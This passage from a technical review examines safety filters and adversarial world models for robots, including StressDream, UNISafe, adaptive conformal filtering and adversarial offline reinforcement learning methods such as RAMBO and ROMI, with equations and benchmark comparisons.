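The closed bag is the cleaner test of the two because nothing can fall out of it, whereas the sweets could spill. Moving an open bag of gummy bears is one of the six tasks, and Seo and colleagues describe its risk of spilling as smaller than that of coffee beans, not as zero. The model may have shown no spill because it had learned how sticky sweets behave, or because a local search did not reach a rare event. These are also individual examples, so they do not establish an error rate.

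In a driving example, StressDream steered the video model towards a shorter distance to the vehicle ahead. In the resulting video, that vehicle stayed where it was while the robot's car kept moving. The gap would have closed further if the vehicle had reversed towards the camera, but that is very unlikely in traffic. Without the plausibility terms, the video showed distorted vehicle shapes sliding backwards.

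Another test steered two versions of Vista towards a collision. One had received further training on data that included collisions, and the other had never been trained on them. Even with steering, videos from the version without collision training matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from the other version. In one example, the other vehicle vanished just before the impact.

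Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that steering brings out only events the model supports. But a collision was possible in those scenes, so a safety check based on this result would miss a danger. The vanishing vehicle is also physically impossible. Keeping the noise typical protected against invented crashes, but it did not stop the model from producing an impossible escape by itself.

### Choosing which demonstrations to imitate

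The method also improved a robot's task success. Seo and colleagues started with 40 successful demonstrations per task and used StressDream to look for a possible failure in each. They trained the π0.5 policy on these demonstrations, with a weight of 1 for those that still succeeded under steering and 0.1 for those that failed. The weight affected both how often a demonstration was sampled and how much it counted each time, so one that failed under steering had about a hundredth of the influence of one that succeeded.

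In 20 trials per task on the real arm, the resulting policy succeeded more often on every task than a policy trained with equal weight on all the demonstrations. This is indirect evidence that StressDream was not severely over-pessimistic. If it had flagged every demonstration, all of them would have had the same weight, and the two policies should have performed about the same. Flagging at random would mostly have discarded good data.

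The experiment did not test demonstrations selected by random sampling, or by steering without the plausibility terms. It therefore shows that the flags were useful, but not how much of the benefit came from keeping the imagined failures plausible. A false alarm does less harm here than in a safety filter, because the robot only loses one example to learn from.

### What typical noise cannot fix

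StressDream assumes that typical noise produces plausible video, which is true only to the extent that the model is good. If the model generates impossible events from typical noise, the adversary may select them, and the penalties will not prevent this. Seo's master's thesis, *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* (2026), therefore limits StressDream to randomness in the system itself, where one action can have several outcomes. For situations the model has learned too little about, the thesis relies on the earlier filter, which treats unfamiliar transitions as failures.

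The scorer can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues report that the search sometimes raised the score without any meaningful change in the video. A person watching the clip would see that nothing had spilled, but an automatic check that relies on the score would record a failure and reject a safe action. They find large vision-language models less prone to this error than scorers trained for one task, but the scores still depend on how the question is worded, and the wording may need to change for each scene.

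StressDream is too slow to use while a robot moves, so for now it can only examine action sequences in advance. On one high-end graphics processor, Vista takes one to two minutes to generate a clip, and a 20-step search takes about half an hour. Almost all of that time goes into generating video, so 20 random samples would take nearly as long. Faster video models would speed up both the search and random sampling.

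## Adjusting caution to the model's observed errors

StressDream has to finish its search before the robot moves. A filter that runs during the task can compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If the model has been right for several seconds, there is less reason for the filter to allow for large errors in the next step. If the model has just been wrong several times in a row, error limits set from old recordings may be too tight.

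### What to do about unfamiliar states

Researchers disagree about how a filter should handle states unlike the training data. UNISafe, a 2025 filter by Seo and colleagues, treats them as unsafe, while LUCID prevents its adversary from using them. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal set the filter's caution according to how wrong the model's recent predictions were, rather than whether a state is familiar.

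Suppose a robot arm that has handled only plastic plates must lift a steel one. UNISafe may stop the arm from lifting it because the recordings contain nothing similar. Cao and Bansal's filter restricts the arm tightly at first, loosens the restrictions if the plate moves as predicted, and tightens them again if it doesn't. This works if small errors come before the damage. But a Jenga tower may stand exactly as predicted until the push that topples it, and a filter that adjusts only after seeing errors would then tighten too late.

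UNISafe's false alarms depend heavily on how it measures unfamiliarity. Each of its $K$ networks predicts a bell curve $p_k$, and it scores their disagreement by

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log \int p(x)^2\,dx.$$

$H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, because the spatula may or may not be oily, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If five networks predict curves of equal width that don't overlap, the score is $\log 5$, about 1.6. The score therefore rises when the networks lack data, but not when the outcome is merely random.

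In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues compared their score with the variance of the networks' average predictions. They say this variance does not separate missing data from randomness.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
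| Nominal, no check for unfamiliar transitions | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe with the variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with the disagreement score | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The variance version had slightly fewer failures than the standard one, but it succeeded less often than the robot did with no filter.

The threshold matters as much as the score. In a car test where the recordings never entered the forbidden region, the filter flagged 7% of safe states and missed 5% of unsafe ones at the calibrated threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 raised the false alarm rate to 15%, and raising it by 0.3 increased the miss rate to 57%.

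### A threshold that follows recent errors

Ordinary conformal calibration sets its threshold before the robot starts and relies on new data resembling the old. Gibbs and Candès removed that assumption in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method takes the threshold from the errors seen so far and keeps changing which quantile it uses. At step $t$, a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the stored errors lies at or below the threshold, and after each new error the program updates

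$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the new error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\lambda$ is the step size. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, the values that Cao and Bansal use, two misses followed by a small error have this effect:

| Event | Calculation | New $\alpha_t$ | Threshold at |
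|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.20 | 80th percentile |
| Miss | 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) | 0.16 | 84th percentile |
| Miss | 0.16 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) | 0.12 | 88th percentile |
| Error below the threshold | 0.12 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 0) | 0.13 | 87th percentile |

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a small error raises it by 0.01, so these changes cancel out when one error in five is a miss. Five misses in a row at the start bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, which makes the threshold infinite.

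The method has a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the errors come from. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

The parameter can't drift far outside the range 0 to 1. Below zero, the infinite threshold makes a miss impossible, so the next update raises the parameter. Above one, every error counts as a miss, so the next update lowers it. With these settings, the average miss rate after $T$ steps is therefore within $17/T$ of 20%. This bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps, 17 points after 100, and too loose to be useful after ten.

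*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. For example, a robot that makes 15 decisions a second could have 20 misses in 100 steps, all during the 1.3 seconds when the egg is sliding.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this update to change the safety value at which a filter steps in. Their method, ACoFi, estimates an action's safety, then estimates it again when the next image arrives. The more the first estimates have tended to exceed the second, the higher the safety value it requires of the next action. Huriot and colleagues consider UNISafe potentially too conservative because it keeps a robot out of unseen regions even when nothing there is dangerous.

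ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that drives to a series of goals among obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps per method. Without a filter, the car reached 5.92 goals per run and spent 287 steps in states that were unsafe according to the learned value. With a fixed-threshold filter, it reached 1.16 goals and spent 140 steps in such states. With ACoFi, at a target of 0.2, it reached 1.20 goals and spent 36 unsafe steps. Adapting the threshold thus removed about three quarters of the unsafe steps that remained under the fixed threshold, without reducing the number of goals reached. But the car reached about 80% fewer goals with either filter than without one, and the count of unsafe steps is based on a learned score, not on collisions.

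### Searching a ball around the prediction

Cao and Bansal object that both of ACoFi's estimates depend on a critic trained inside the world model. If the model is wrong, the estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong about the robot. Their own filter compares the model's prediction with the observation:

1. The encoder turns the new camera images into a latent state $z_t$. The program computes its distance from the state the model had predicted, $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$.
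2. It stores this error and uses the adaptive update to find the next threshold, $q_{t+1}$.
3. The model predicts the state $\hat z_{t+1}$ that would follow from the task policy's proposed action.
4. Gradient search looks for the lowest safety value within a ball around that prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{z} V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max}).$$

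5. If this value is at or below a set level, the fallback takes over.

An error therefore triggers the fallback only when it could bring the safety value down to the filter's threshold. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.6, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter switches to the fallback at 0.15. The lowest value is 0.4 within a radius of 1 and 0.2 within a radius of 2, so the robot proceeds. Within a radius of 3 it is zero, so the fallback takes over. Where the safety value is flat, even a large error doesn't lower it.

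This search also keeps worst cases from accumulating over a plan. The safety value is trained in the ordinary way on nominal predictions, and the adversary changes only the next state, so a false failure can't spread backwards through the recursion. However, the value does not account for errors the model may make on later steps.

### Why the radius needs a cap

The search has no OOD limit like LUCID's. The ball contains every latent state within a given distance, whether or not the real system could reach it. After a run of misses, the adaptive threshold can become infinite, so only the cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search near the prediction. Without the cap, the search could cover the whole latent space, where it would almost certainly find a low value for any action, and the robot would stop.

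Cao and Bansal set the cap on the filter's radius from recorded trajectories. For each trajectory, they find the error that only a fraction $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of its steps exceed, then take a high quantile of these values across trajectories. In simulation, they used 100 trajectories and got a cap of 2.0. The filter starts with its radius at the cap because it has no recent errors to use, and it can shrink the radius as it observes them.

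A cap based on ordinary recordings also limits how well the filter can respond to a large change. If the cap is 2 and the model's errors settle at 3, the true next state lies outside the ball every time. Raising the cap would include the true state, but also many more impossible ones.

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the true state falls outside the ball is at most

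$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

In the simulation, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.1 and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ was 0.05, so over 100 steps the theorem allows up to 47% of true states to fall outside (20% + 10% + 17%), with 95% probability. The real-robot experiment used 30 calibration trajectories, with both parameters set to 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the bound is 56% and holds with only 75% probability.

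Even a much tighter bound would not make the imagined failures plausible. Like LUCID's calibration, the theorem covers only the states that occurred, so it would still hold if every other point in the ball were impossible. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this. They also note that the theorem assumes new trajectories resemble those in the calibration set, which may contain none of the recovery movements that the filter causes.

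### A slippery floor and a vase

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car, using a world model trained on 1,500 drives over a normal floor. In the test, one zone made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error jumped as the car entered the zone, the ball grew, and the fallback steered the car clear of the obstacle. With UNISafe, the car crashed. Its networks had all been trained on the normal floor, so they all predicted the normal speed and disagreed no more inside the zone than outside. The car also crashed with ACoFi, because its critic rated the car as getting safer for several steps after it sped up. This is one illustrated drive, so it shows how these warning signals can fail but not how often they do.

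Next, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The recordings consisted of 1,714 safe runs and 1,286 failures. With only the model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a comparable success rate. They then made the model's predictions fit the observations less well by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or giving it images up to four steps old.

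Under these changes UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. The disagreement score kept crossing its threshold, and the fallback tended to take the arm into other unfamiliar states, where it stalled and could not recover. The filter raised too many alarms for the arm, although it had raised too few for the car. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's richer images and varied contacts made the networks disagree more often.

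Their own filter had the highest success rate under the changes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the nominal filter, though it too left more runs unfinished than before. They explain that the fallback pulls the arm back to safety, but the task policy then has to resume from a position that wasn't in its training data. They also reasonably argue that an unfinished run is less bad than a broken vase. But the comparison doesn't separate runs stopped by real dangers from those stopped by imagined ones, so it can't show how many runs were left unfinished because of over-pessimism.

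### Throwing tomatoes

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, they replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each filter, for 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, but the nominal filter and ACoFi prevented few. When the model's images were delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

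The successful recordings test for false alarms. Cao and Bansal report that, overall, their filter reduced failures while preserving task completion. But the replays are an easy test of task completion because a recording continues whatever the filter does. UNISafe therefore could not stall here as it had in simulation.

Because of the extra search, a step took 40 milliseconds on average, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters. This still fits within the 67 milliseconds available.

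One of these replays also contains a large error unrelated to danger. The prediction error spiked before the throw, as the arm grasped the dustpan and the tomato bounced about unpredictably.

### Does prediction error signal danger?

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) found that a world model's prediction errors hardly distinguished successful plans from failed ones in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The test covered 256 trajectories in each of four settings, ranging from expert recordings used in training to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors were larger in the less familiar settings, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped in both world models tested.

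Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, found that their robot model failed more often when its predictions were less accurate. The model imagines a short video of the future and derives its actions from it. They compared the imagined futures with what followed and divided the runs into quarters by error. The failure rate rose steadily from 4.9% in the quarter with the smallest errors to 21.2% in the quarter with the largest.

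Both results can be true, partly because the two papers measure error differently. Maes and colleagues use the raw error over a whole trajectory, which also depends on how much the scene moves, so a bouncing tomato produces a large error in both good and bad runs. Zhang and colleagues adjust each error for what is normal for that task and stage, and count only the first three stretches of action, when a mistake can still spoil the rest of the run.

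In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a wrong imagined future leads directly to a wrong action. On Push-T, however, the planner uses predictions only to rank candidate plans, so an error shared by all the predictions doesn't change which plan ranks highest.

Besides, failures can rise fourfold while many successful and failed runs still have similar early errors. Even in the quarter of runs with the largest early errors, 79% succeeded. A robot that stopped whenever its early errors reached that level would abandon nearly four successful runs for every failure it avoided, and it would miss the failures in the other three quarters, which were at least 40% of the total.

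Prediction error may thus be a good reason to search more widely, even though it is a poor reason to stop. In Cao and Bansal's filter, a larger error only widens the search. The weakness is that the search region is a ball, so an error in predicting the background widens it in every direction, including the one in which the vase falls over.

Some Push-T results support treating unfamiliarity as a warning. Changing the background colour cut one model's planning success from 50.8% to 6%, and changing the block's colour cut it to 22%, though neither affects how the block moves. Maes and colleagues conclude that planning fails more because of unfamiliar inputs than because of the size of the prediction error. Filtering out such plans would be justified, even though the scene was harmless.

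### Networks that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks can also miss prediction errors, as Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) show in *Biased Dreams* on four simulated control tasks. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and followed imagined rollouts for 50 steps, comparing the predicted body positions with those a simulator gave for the same actions. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

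Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions drift towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data, regardless of what the real system would do. The networks have learned those parts well, so their predictions agree. When models predict physical coordinates instead of latent states, their rollouts tend to become unstable and disagreement tends to rise with the error. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of a few rollouts, and the researchers present it as an observation rather than a firm finding.

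In their tests, the drift also made the models overestimate rewards, so in a safety filter it would be more likely to cause missed dangers than false alarms. The drift matters most for UNISafe's training, which relies on long imagined rollouts. During operation, the filter checks one step at a time from a fresh observation, and Berger and colleagues accept disagreement as a guide to uncertainty over such short predictions. But the slippery car shows that disagreement can fail there too. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that in a driving simulator, disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, where guessing would score 0.5.

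### Remembering where the model fails

Cao and Bansal's filter keeps a single list of errors. If the model does badly on one kind of movement, the filter becomes more cautious about the next movement, even if the model predicts that one well. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate records for different conditions, places and prediction lengths. Each time a planner relies on a prediction, the program later records whether it came true. To estimate how far to trust the next prediction, it combines the success rate in similar circumstances with signals from the model itself. If fewer than 25 outcomes match exactly, it includes outcomes from less similar circumstances.

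When trust is too low, the robot doesn't retreat to a fallback. It relies on a shorter prediction or takes another look. In a simple comparison of costs, relying on a prediction makes sense if its chance of being right satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{look}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}.$$

If a look takes 2 seconds and a failed prediction costs 20, the robot should act when $p$ is above 0.9.

A method that refuses more predictions will usually have fewer failures, whether or not it refuses the right ones. Li and colleagues therefore compared their method with random refusal at the same rate. Across ten random seeds of a manipulation task, their method's rate of failures per prediction used was 4.8 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7). The records help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

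They also describe how a robot can easily come to distrust an accurate model. In their task, contact moved objects randomly by about 3.4 cm. With a tolerance of 2.5 cm, even an accurate model would fail about half its checks, and the robot would reject predictions that could not be improved. This distrust can last, because the robot may never check a prediction it doesn't act on. If the robot looks again instead of stopping, it gets some of the missing evidence.

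## Adversarial models in learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and results, and it tries nothing in the real world until training is over. Unlike DreamLedger's robot, which can take another look when it has low confidence in a prediction, the program has no real outcomes to correct its mistaken predictions during training. Most methods are therefore deliberately pessimistic about whatever the log does not cover.

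### Actions that nobody recorded

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses a toy task to show how a policy can exploit a model's errors. Actions range from −1 to 1, but the log contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3. A model fitted to the log predicted that an action near 1 would do even better, and a policy trained inside the model chose that action. Optimistic planners exploit model errors in the same way.

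Two earlier methods, MOPO and MOReL, lower the reward for unfamiliar actions. In its simplest form, the altered reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, for instance how much several networks disagree, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The predicted transitions stay as they were, so the program imagines no particular failure. Such a penalty can still cause over-pessimism if the networks disagree about a harmless action. Rigter and colleagues avoid it because neural networks' uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. Their method, RAMBO, changes the predicted transitions instead, and it uses the world model itself as the adversary.

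### Training the model against the policy

RAMBO tries to solve a problem that Uehara and Sun had analysed in theory:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}_D} V^{\pi}_{\hat T}, \qquad \mathcal{M}_D = \Big\{\hat T : \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\hat T_{\text{ML}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)^2\Big] \le \xi \Big\}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\hat T}$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\hat T$, not a safety value. $\hat T_{\text{ML}}$ is the model that best fits the log $D$. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

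To find a bad model, RAMBO calculates how a change in the model's parameters $\phi$ would change the policy's value:

$$\nabla_\phi V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\phi \log \hat T_\phi(s', r \mid s,a)\Big].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected value after action $a$, and the first bracket is how much better or worse one imagined outcome is than that expectation. Suppose a tilted egg is equally likely to land on the plate (worth 1) or on the table (worth −1). The expected value is 0, so the bracket is 1 for the plate and −1 for the table. A step against the gradient makes the plate less likely and the table more likely.

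Repeating this step alone would soon make every outcome terrible, so RAMBO also trains the model to fit the log. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \lambda V^{\pi}_\phi - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log \hat T_\phi(s', r \mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term rewards the model for assigning high probability to recorded outcomes. Rigter and colleagues fix the weight $\lambda$ by hand, usually at 0.0003, and alternate between improving the policy and worsening the model. In the toy task, the retrained model still accurately predicted the results of recorded actions but predicted bad results for the others, and the policy settled near 0.3.

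RAMBO was tested on D4RL, a benchmark of logs from simulated tasks. The locomotion part of D4RL has four logs for each of three robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. RAMBO's scores on the 12 logs added up to 826, compared with 773 for MOReL and 413 for MOPO. Without the adversarial term, RAMBO's total was 694.

The adversary did not help on every log. On four of the 12, the best of the three settings tested gave it zero weight. With imagined rollouts of five steps, the adversary raised the score for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 36.7 to 93.5 on a log of mixed quality. On the corresponding log for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, it lowered the score from 85.0 to 62.1, although those runs varied widely.

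The timing of pessimism can also affect performance. COMBO, an earlier method, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions from the start. In another toy task, the log covers several separate clusters of actions, and the best cluster earns 1.5 on average. Over 20 runs, COMBO averaged 1.41 and RAMBO 1.49. In one run that Rigter and colleagues examined, COMBO's low estimates between clusters left the policy stuck at an inferior cluster. RAMBO's estimates start optimistic and fall gradually, which gives the policy time to reach the best cluster.

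### A limit that holds only on average

Rigter and colleagues point out that RAMBO's uncertainty set restricts the model only at recorded states and actions. If nobody recorded a tilt of 15 degrees, the adversary may predict that the egg flies off the spatula at that angle, and this prediction does not count toward the limit $\xi$.

Limiting only the average also allows large changes within the log. With $\xi = 0.01$, the adversary could change 1% of the predictions by the maximum distance of 1 and leave the other 99% unchanged. In a log of 10,000 transitions, it could replace the predicted outcomes of 100, perhaps all those in which the egg starts to slide. LUCID limits each prediction separately, so its adversary can't make larger changes to some predictions by leaving others unchanged.

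Even so, the exact solution of this problem comes with a useful guarantee. With high probability, for any comparison policy $\pi^*$,

$$V^{\pi^*}_T - V^{\pi}_T \;\le\; \frac{c\,\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \times\; (\text{a term that shrinks with more data and a smaller } \xi).$$

$T$ is the real system, and $c$ is a constant. $C_{\pi^*}$ measures how badly the log covers the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits. It is at most the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi^*$ visits the pair divided by how often the pair occurs in the log.

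The guarantee holds despite the gap because the adversary can change little about well-recorded situations. A policy that keeps to them retains most of its value even in the worst allowed model, so the learner always has a reasonable option. False predictions of disaster elsewhere therefore can't make it do much worse than the best behaviour the log covers. They can still keep it from finding better behaviour outside the log, and the guarantee doesn't protect against that loss.

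The bound is also loose, because its factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. The bound assumes an exact solution, which alternating gradient steps may not reach.

### When the adversarial weight goes up

A weight of 0.0003 leaves the adversary little influence. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested larger weights in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. On a log from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, weights up to 0.005 hardly changed the value estimates, but at 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates collapsed to very negative numbers. At 0.1 the gradients also exploded, meaning the training updates grew out of control. This happened on two of nine logs at a weight of 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

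The collapse is fairly direct evidence of over-pessimism. A real robot can lose only a limited amount of reward per step, so an estimate that keeps falling must eventually drop below any score the robot could get. But some of the collapse is numerical failure rather than excessive pessimism in a stable model. Rigter and colleagues had already warned that a high weight can make training unstable and values extremely negative.

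Qiao and colleagues give two reasons. RAMBO fixes the weight, whereas in the original problem it should adjust until the model meets its limit. The gradient also pushes the model towards regions where the value falls steeply, and these may lie far from the logged data. They also conclude that very small weights have almost no effect on performance. That conflicts with Rigter and colleagues' result for Hopper, where a weight of 0.0003 more than doubled the score. The two groups ran different implementations, which may explain the disagreement.

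### The worst state within a radius

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, measures change by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one prediction into another. They limit its average over the log to $\xi$, and then replace the search over models by a search over states:

$$\min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\big[\hat V(s')\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T_{\text{ML}}}\Big[\min_{\|\hat s - s'\| \le \xi} \hat V(\hat s)\Big].$$

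The right-hand side takes each predicted state, looks for the worst state within a radius $\xi$, and averages the results.

The two sides are not equal in general. If the model predicts one definite position for an egg, for example, the value might be 0 less than 10 cm from that position and −100 everywhere else. When $\xi$ limits the average distance to 1 cm, an adversary can move 10% of the probability by 10 cm, which lowers the expected value to −10. The right-hand side is 0 because no state within 1 cm is bad. The equation holds if the limit applies to every move separately. ROMI uses the right-hand side in practice, so it excludes the rare long jumps that its formal set would allow.

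To measure whether the model is pessimistic enough, ROMI compares the value of its predictions with the worst value near each recorded next state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RVL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\hat V(\hat s) - \min_{i \le N} \hat V(\tilde s_i)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The $\tilde s_i$ are $N$ random states near the recorded one, where $N$ is usually ten. RAMBO keeps its predictions accurate on the logged data and makes them pessimistic elsewhere. ROMI aims for mild pessimism on the logged data and relies on the network to generalize it to other situations.

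This loss compares only values, so a model could satisfy it by predicting an absurd state that happened to have the right value, such as an egg hovering in mid-air. Qiao and colleagues therefore train the model to predict the recorded transitions and use the loss only to adjust how much each one counts. A small network gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2, and the program adjusts these weights so that the resulting model has a lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RVL}}$. In tests on two logs, training on the loss alone, without the weighting, made predictions less accurate and lowered scores.

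The weighting also limits the harm from the Euclidean ball, which can contain impossible states. Hopper's state includes its joint angles and torso height, and the ball lets them vary independently. If the robot is standing, lowering the torso without changing the joint angles puts its foot through the floor. But the model never trains on such a state as a target. A false low value in the ball can at most make some recorded transitions count four times as much as others, which biases the model towards bad outcomes that are in the data.

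The radius $\xi$ is also only a rough control on pessimism, because its effect depends on the number of state dimensions. Hopper's state has 11 dimensions. If the value has a constant slope and the ten samples lie at distance $\xi$ in random directions, the worst sample lowers the value a little under half as much as the worst point in the ball would.

The next table gives total scores from Qiao and colleagues' comparison. NeoRL is a benchmark with narrower logs from more cautious policies. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze.

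| Benchmark | RAMBO | ROMI | Best other method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 logs | 804.1 | 953.5 | 927.5 (Count-MORL) |
| NeoRL, 9 logs | 382.8 | 472.2 | 466.3 (CQL) |
| AntMaze, 6 logs | 94.6 | 190.9 | 173.4 (MOBILE) |

The AntMaze figure for ROMI is the sum of its six success rates, although the paper prints 186.5. ROMI clearly improves on RAMBO, but its lead over the best alternatives is much smaller, and CQL uses no world model. Rigter and colleagues report 378.0 on the same six AntMaze logs for IQL, which also uses no model. A better adversary has therefore not made world models the best choice there.

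Increasing ROMI's radius steadily lowered its value estimates, but they did not collapse on either of the two logs tested, even at a radius of 10. However, Qiao and colleagues chose the radius for each task by its score, and their choices ranged from 0.01 to 1. A robotics team that uses offline learning to avoid real trials may not have such scores. When Rigter and colleagues chose RAMBO's settings from the value estimates alone, its locomotion total fell from 826 to 786.

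### Limiting the adversary wherever the policy goes

Another way to close RAMBO's gap is to measure the adversary's changes in the imagined rollouts as well as in the recorded data. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) does this in its method, RMBPO. The agent in RMBPO keeps collecting new data, so the method is not offline, but its adversary would suit an offline method.

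RMBPO keeps the ordinary model $p$ as it is and trains a second network $g$, which takes the ordinary prediction and returns a worse one. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(g \,\|\, p) + \eta\, \log g(s', r \mid s,a)\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)\Big],$$

with the average taken over states that the policy reaches in imagined rollouts. The KL divergence therefore counts in unfamiliar places too, and it has the same order as LUCID's. It is still a penalty, not a firm limit, and it measures the distance from the ordinary model, which may itself be wrong far from the data.

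The changes the adversary learned for Hopper look physically reasonable. It made the torso rotate slightly faster and the thigh and leg slightly slower, which makes the robot harder to control, but altered positions and angles by only a few millionths. A real disturbance would do much the same over one short step, because forces act on velocities first. After training, Herremans and colleagues changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction. RMBPO did better than the same method without an adversary in most tests, though each method had only three training runs.

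### Adding caution after training

An adversary that takes part in training can spoil the policy, as RAMBO's collapse shows. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and adds the adversary while the agent runs. At each step, the agent simulates several action sequences. After each predicted state, it uses one to three gradient steps to find a worse state within a fixed Euclidean distance, then continues the rollout from there. It acts on the sequences that perform best under these changes.

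This resembles Cao and Bansal's search in a ball, but it repeats the search at every imagined step, up to 40 times for Hopper. The worst cases can therefore add up, and each altered state takes the model further from what it knows. The method stops a rollout when any two of its networks disagree by more than a threshold:

$$\max_{i,j}\, \big\| p_i(s,a) - p_j(s,a) \big\| > h.$$

On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, the method did better than the original policy when it used this check and worse when it didn't. The check alone doesn't explain the gain, because a version that planned with the check but without the adversary was less robust in most tests.

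On Hopper with a heavier or lighter torso, ball sizes from 0.045 to 0.075 improved robustness, but a size of 0.12 reduced performance. The main attraction of the approach is that an engineer can change the ball size without retraining anything. However, it adds time to every step. With rollouts of 20 steps, each action on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, which allowed only about seven to eleven actions a second.

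### Letting the policy anticipate the adversary

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, blame RAMBO's excess caution on its alternating between updates to the policy and the model. Each update treats the other as fixed, although the worst-case model depends on the policy. Their method, ROMBRL, calculates how the model would respond to a change in the policy and includes that response in the policy update. Unlike RAMBO, it also adjusts the weight on the model's constraint during training.

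Its uncertainty set has the same gap as RAMBO's, because it too limits the model only on average over the log:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ML}} \,\|\, P)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

The order of the KL divergence is the reverse of LUCID's, so the adversary can't turn a 50% chance of a steering flip into a certainty. But it can triple the width of a bell curve with a divergence of only 0.65, compared with 2.9 in LUCID's order. The wider curve gives much more probability to extreme outcomes that may be impossible.

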